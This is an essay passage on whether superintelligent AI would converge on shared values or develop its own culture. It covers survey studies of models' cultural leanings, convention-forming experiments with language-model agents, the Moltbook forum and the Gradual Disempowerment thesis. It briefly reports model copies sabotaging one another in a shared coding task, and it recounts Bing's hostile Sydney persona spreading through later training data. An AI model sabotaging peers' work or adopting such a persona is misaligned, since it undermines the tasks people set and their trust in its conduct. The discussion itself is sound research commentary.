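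In *Culture in the Code* (2026), the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder questions whether values are something an AI could extract from people at all. She criticizes three assumptions in AI research: that developers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a suitable thing to maximize. In her view, values come from taking part in a practice. When people exchange gifts, for example, the delay before a return gift is part of what makes it a gift. Someone who immediately hands over an object of the same price turns the exchange into a trade, even though both people end up with the same goods as they would after a delay.

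She calls the usual approach "thin alignment" and wants a "thick" one that begins with what an action means to the people involved. This is a good objection to an AI that learns what people value only by recording what they choose, but it may not defeat Yudkowsky's proposal, which depends on why people want things and how they would develop together. An AI that understood gifts well enough would presumably predict that people want the delay. Values that come from practices could still converge if people in different societies revised their practices in similar ways.

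### Could moral disagreement have an answer?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, and that people can discover them. If slavery is wrong in this sense, a society that accepts it is mistaken, much as it would be if it denied that germs cause disease. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who defended a view of this kind, hoped that under ideal conditions nearly everyone would come to similar beliefs about what matters. The worldwide loss of support for slavery seems to be evidence for his view, though argument was not the only cause, since the British Navy also suppressed the slave trade by force.

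Some truths may be too hard for anyone to find, so realism doesn't guarantee convergence. People might also agree only because they share a human nature, so convergence wouldn't prove realism. Such agreement would be enough for Yudkowsky's proposal, which concerns human wishes, but it wouldn't extend to every possible mind. Philosophers sometimes imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer. A realist will say he is missing a truth, while an opponent will say he has made no mistake in reasoning. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine could be like him.

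Leibo and colleagues appeal mainly to history, citing evidence that some disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. But people can disagree about a question for a long time even though it has an answer. In the late nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and many geologists thought this far too short. After decades of argument, measurements of radioactive decay eventually showed that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old. People with a few more years of school are also far from the ideal conditions that the axiom describes, so their disagreements are weak evidence of what would happen under those conditions.

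Someone who expects moral convergence still has to say what could bring agreement in ethics, as radioactivity did in geology. Leibo and colleagues can also reply that they are giving practical advice. They leave the long-run question to research and say they "choose" to treat disagreement as basic. That choice makes sense even for someone who expects convergence, because AI systems have to deal with people who disagree now.

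The argument is much weaker where Leibo and colleagues extend it to facts. They propose not to assume convergence "for any kind of question", because standards of evidence are norms too and vary between cultures. They cite the Lille wheel experiment and the study of Hadza bows in support. But people can fail to understand a technique even when there is a fact to understand. Students in Lille could be wrong about the wheels and still see on the track which one was faster.

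Leibo and colleagues set out to reject the distinction between fact and opinion, but they restore most of it when they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. They could drop the claim about facts without changing their four principles.

Another objection to Leibo and colleagues is that their own rules for living together amount to a universal standard. They want people to settle conflicts without violence and to keep any one group from becoming too powerful. A movement that considers conquest a sacred duty would reject both aims. Leibo and colleagues answer that such rules are practical tools, which people can follow out of self-interest or habit without believing in them. They describe some of these rules as belonging to particular political systems, such as liberal democracy. This answer is consistent, but it means that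 their arrangement limits which ways of life it can include, and that people from some cultures set those limits.

Their plans for AI show the problem. They suggest that the company behind a general-purpose model would maintain "fundamental safety guardrails" while others adapt the model for each community. By their own argument, nobody can write neutral guardrails, so the company would be applying part of its thick morality to everyone. Somebody also has to speak for each community. If the elders of a village set the norms for its AI, its answers may favor the elders in disputes with the village's daughters.

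This makes the two proposals more alike than they first appear. Both enforce some things on everyone and allow differences on the rest. Yudkowsky would have a machine predict what people would agree to under better conditions, while Leibo and colleagues rely on what people have actually negotiated. Prediction could help those who have little power in real negotiations, such as the daughters, but they could not check whether the prediction was correct. They could at least object in a negotiation if they were allowed to take part.

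### Which way today's models lean

AI models already answer moral questions, and researchers have tried to find out whose answers they resemble. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) explained in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* how a culture can get into a system through its training data, its labels and its developers' assumptions. For example, a system trained to detect pedestrians on Western streets may fail in cities where people cross the road by different rules. They reported no measurements, but other researchers soon did.

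In a 2024 study, Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten survey questions behind Inglehart's map of the world's values, and compared the models' answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Mohammad Atari and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023 with data from 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled those of the model they tested, with a correlation of −0.70.

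The effect of language is less consistent. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic assembled 2,556 questions from international surveys and translated them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model's answers didn't reliably move closer to those of speakers of those languages. But in 2025 Jackson Lu and colleagues gave psychological tests to GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE, and found that both put more weight on relationships with other people and on context in Chinese than in English. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

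Asking a model to answer like a person from a given country has a larger effect. When Tao and colleagues did this with the three newest models, the answers became more accurate for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. For the rest, the answers did not improve or got worse.

Greater capability does not reliably remove the leaning. In 2025, Jonathan Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' answers with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, which ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, those with better language skills matched local opinion more closely. Successive OpenAI models showed no such trend. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the studies don't show how the models of late 2026 lean. The method also has weaknesses, including one Ariba Khan and colleagues found in 2025: trivial changes in how a question was presented could noticeably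 change a model's apparent values.

Models' values may also be growing more alike. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated how much each model seemed to value each outcome. More capable models had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is overlapping training data, which is also the main rival explanation for why models' representations are similar. A believer in rational convergence could instead take the result as early confirmation.

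None of this settles what an ideal reasoner would conclude. A model trained on today's internet, and then on the judgements of today's raters, would lean towards Protestant Europe whether ideal reasoners would end up with values like those of Sweden or would never agree, because its training would be the same in both cases. The leaning is therefore hardly any evidence for either view. It is a good reason not to treat a current model's moral opinions as neutral, but it is a bad argument for or against Swedish values.

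A better test would imitate the separate continents by training one model only on texts from classical China, another on texts from the medieval Islamic world and a third on modern English texts, then giving all three the same facts and plenty of time to reason. If their values converged, shared training texts would be a much less likely explanation. However, there are probably far too few older texts to train a strong model by current methods. It would also be difficult to add modern facts without adding modern values, because written accounts of those facts usually reflect their writers' opinions.

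## Would machines develop a culture of their own?

Two minds could agree on every fact and value and still have to settle which side to pass each other on. This is the basis of a strong claim about culture, that any population that must coordinate will have conventions, however intelligent its members are. If the claim is true, a society of superintelligent machines would not be culture-free in how it operated.

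Suppose ten machines meet on a narrow road, and each chooses left or right at random. The chance that they all choose the same side is 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 512. Greater intelligence would not improve their chances, because neither side is better. They need a shared rule, and "keep left", "keep right" or "copy the oldest machine" would work equally well. If they can talk, they could toss a coin instead, but they would first have to agree on which of them tosses it and which face means left.

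The argument applies only to problems with several equally good solutions. If rocks block the left side of the road, ten intelligent machines will all keep right without any rule.

### Lewis on convention

The best-known account of convention comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*. His teacher, W. V. Quine, had doubted that language could rest on conventions, since people would seem to need a language in order to agree on them. Lewis replied that a convention doesn't require an agreement. In his home town in Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume a call, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because the line would be engaged if both rang. Without any agreement, residents came to expect the original caller to ring back.

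On Lewis's account, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if, roughly:

- nearly everyone follows it and expects the others to;
- people prefer to follow it as long as the others do;
- some other regularity would also have worked, if people had followed that one instead; and
- all of this is common knowledge, so that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

A convention can start from a precedent, or because one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central station.

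This account does not depend on people being slow or ignorant. A more intelligent group might settle on a convention faster or replace a bad one more easily, but each member would still want to do what fitted with the others' behaviour.

### Language models that settle on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of language models would form conventions without anyone in charge. In the main experiment, each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. The researchers repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each agent chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a group.

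If all 24 had chosen at random, they would have agreed about once in 10<sup>23</sup> attempts. But the groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds with all but the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference at first. When agents running Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history to go on, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, close enough to half to be chance. By their third interaction they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups tended to end up with M. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing only an agent's first choice would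 therefore have missed the bias present in each agent.

The researchers also added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, the figure was about 25 per cent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added, so machine conventions can be much less stable than human ones.

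The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game from their training data and reproduced the expected result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that models shown the instructions interpreted the game as having only one partner. The best strategy with one partner is to keep using the first letter that works. In a group, this would leave different pairs stuck on different letters.

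This is a good reply to the idea that the models were following a script, but they must have learned a great deal about coordination from human writing. Their conventions are therefore not entirely culture-free in origin, though this doesn't affect the claim about how those conventions operate. The experiment is also an imperfect test of Lewis's account. The agents believed they had only one partner, so they could not have had common knowledge of what a whole group did, and they only partly met his definition.

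### Rules with no apparent point

A shared name helps agents coordinate, but human societies also have many rules that seem to do nothing useful, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that such rules can help a group indirectly.

Their agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error to collect berries. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the berries were worth 4 points each and came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry it collected was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry was responsible.

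Agents could also punish each other with a beam. The agent using it lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, and any agent that then hit it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. An agent that hit others indiscriminately would therefore gain points overall only if more than four in seven of its targets had broken a taboo.

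Other groups had a second taboo, against a harmless berry. Agents in these groups learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, probably because they had more violations to practise on. They also did better overall in the middle stages of learning. Any of the 23 harmless colours could presumably have worked, so the choice of berry was arbitrary. Ayres would have called the second taboo ceremonial, but here it was useful because it helped agents follow a rule that protected them.

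The researchers wrote the taboos and set the rewards for enforcing them, so the study does not show that machines would invent such rules. The agents were also still learning. A superintelligence that could identify the poison at once, or had already learned to enforce rules, would have less use for a taboo that serves as practice.

### AI agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon seemed to have a much richer culture than any experiment had produced. Its agents appeared to found a religion, Crustafarianism, and to invent a private language. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this came from people.

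The software behind the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, and repeated prompting by its owner should make the timing less regular. Li measured how much the gaps between posts varied for the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. By this test, 15.3 per cent were acting autonomously, 54.8 per cent were under human influence, and 29.9 per cent were unclear. None of the six most talked-about episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

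A shutdown of about 44 hours gave some support to the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular posters, far more than their usual share. But timing is only a rough guide, because a server fault can disrupt an autonomous agent's schedule and a person can schedule posts. Even regular agents had personality files that shaped what they wrote, so the 15.3 per cent figure does not measure how much behaviour was free of human influence.

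Other studies of Moltbook disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them, though they had little real dialogue. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for agents adapting to one another over time and found "a stark divergence from human social dynamics". If Li is right about how often people intervened, people may also have caused some of the conformity reported in *MoltNet*.

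*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) provides better evidence of spontaneous conventions. It describes two incidents in which agents made up rules for sharing an online space and spread them by imitation. The agents showed no sign, however, of the solidarity that human customs often express.

### A single mind or many copies

A single superintelligence might have nobody to coordinate with. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, distinguish a society, whose members have objectives of their own, from a "hive-mind". If one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it, they count as one system because they all serve the same goal. (By their standards, which also include shared rules, autonomy and a large population, no AI society exists yet.)

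Even a hive-mind would contain some arbitrary choices. For instance, computers can store the bytes of a number starting from either end, and the parts of a system have to read each other's data in the right order. But if a designer fixes the order in advance, no part learns it from another, so it is hardly culture. The objection therefore succeeds for a system that is truly single and interacts with nobody else. Such a system could operate without culture, although it would still have cultural origins if it had learned from human writing.

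A single machine system might not stay single for long. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a system with parts on both planets could not exchange information between them before every decision. The parts would have different experiences and might develop different habits.

Identical copies might also avoid the need for conventions by all reasoning to the same choice. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. In the naming experiments, agents that could choose any letter overwhelmingly chose A. But A stands out because people put it first in the alphabet, so these agents may have been relying on a convention they had inherited.

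Identical reasoning also fails when agents need to do different things. Two copies cut off during a phone call would both call back or both wait. Ten copies with ten tasks would all choose the same task, and if they chose at random, they would cover all ten only about once in 2,756 attempts. Anthropic saw a similar problem when agents competing for places in a shared job queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests giving such agents a forum where they can agree on protocols. Numbering the copies would also work, but they would still need a convention for whether the first copy takes the first task or the last.

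### Conventions and shared meaning

Even so, a convention is far less than a culture, which Guilbeault and colleagues, following anthropologists such as Geertz, treat as a network of publicly shared meanings. In Los Molinas, the rule about boiled water was part of a scheme that also covered food, medicine and illness, so an outsider who understood the rule learned something about how the villagers saw the world. Knowing that a group of language models uses "M" reveals nothing else about the group.

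This criticism is fair. Of the three things that "culture" covers, the experiments show norms of the simplest kind and very little shared meaning. Some agents have gone slightly further. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Copies of older models often sabotaged each other, while 98 per cent of runs with a newer model, Mythos 5, ended in a truce. In one case, quoted in a LessWrong post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, the copies held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up their instructions. A contest with a binding result is a small institution, though the copies had presumably learned about contests from people.

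Under the endpoint claim, culture's contribution falls to nothing, so the claim is false for a society of machines if that society needs even a few conventions. Defenders could make the weaker claim that only shared meanings will disappear, but they would need a separate argument for it. Machine meanings might also be hard for people to recognize. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) recommends asking what patterns emerge among agents rather than whether AI is like a human being, and does not expect a machine culture to reproduce a human one.

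### A culture that needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect machines to have much more culture than this. It treats practices, beliefs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. So far, all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the harm they can do, because a practice that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. Even a harmless practice can die out for lack of hosts. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and only two or three in recent years.

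AI could remove this limit, because it might take over from people in creating, choosing and passing on culture. A practice could then spread because it is easy for AI systems to interpret and transmit, whether or not it benefits people. An early example in the paper is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and some of this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behave similarly.

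But Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to keep the character from returning. People also made it famous, so they were still doing much of the selecting, and Moltbook suggests this was still true in early 2026. The argument is therefore mainly a forecast, and it depends on people continuing to hand cultural work to machines because machines do it more cheaply or better.

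In the milder version of the forecast, human culture flourishes but loses influence. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now reach more people than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. AI systems would produce most news, stories and teaching, still largely for people. In the extreme version, they would produce culture mainly for one another. In either version, the likely outcome is a culture that depends less and less on people. This is very different from technology without culture, though people who could no longer follow what the machines were doing might find it hard to tell the difference.
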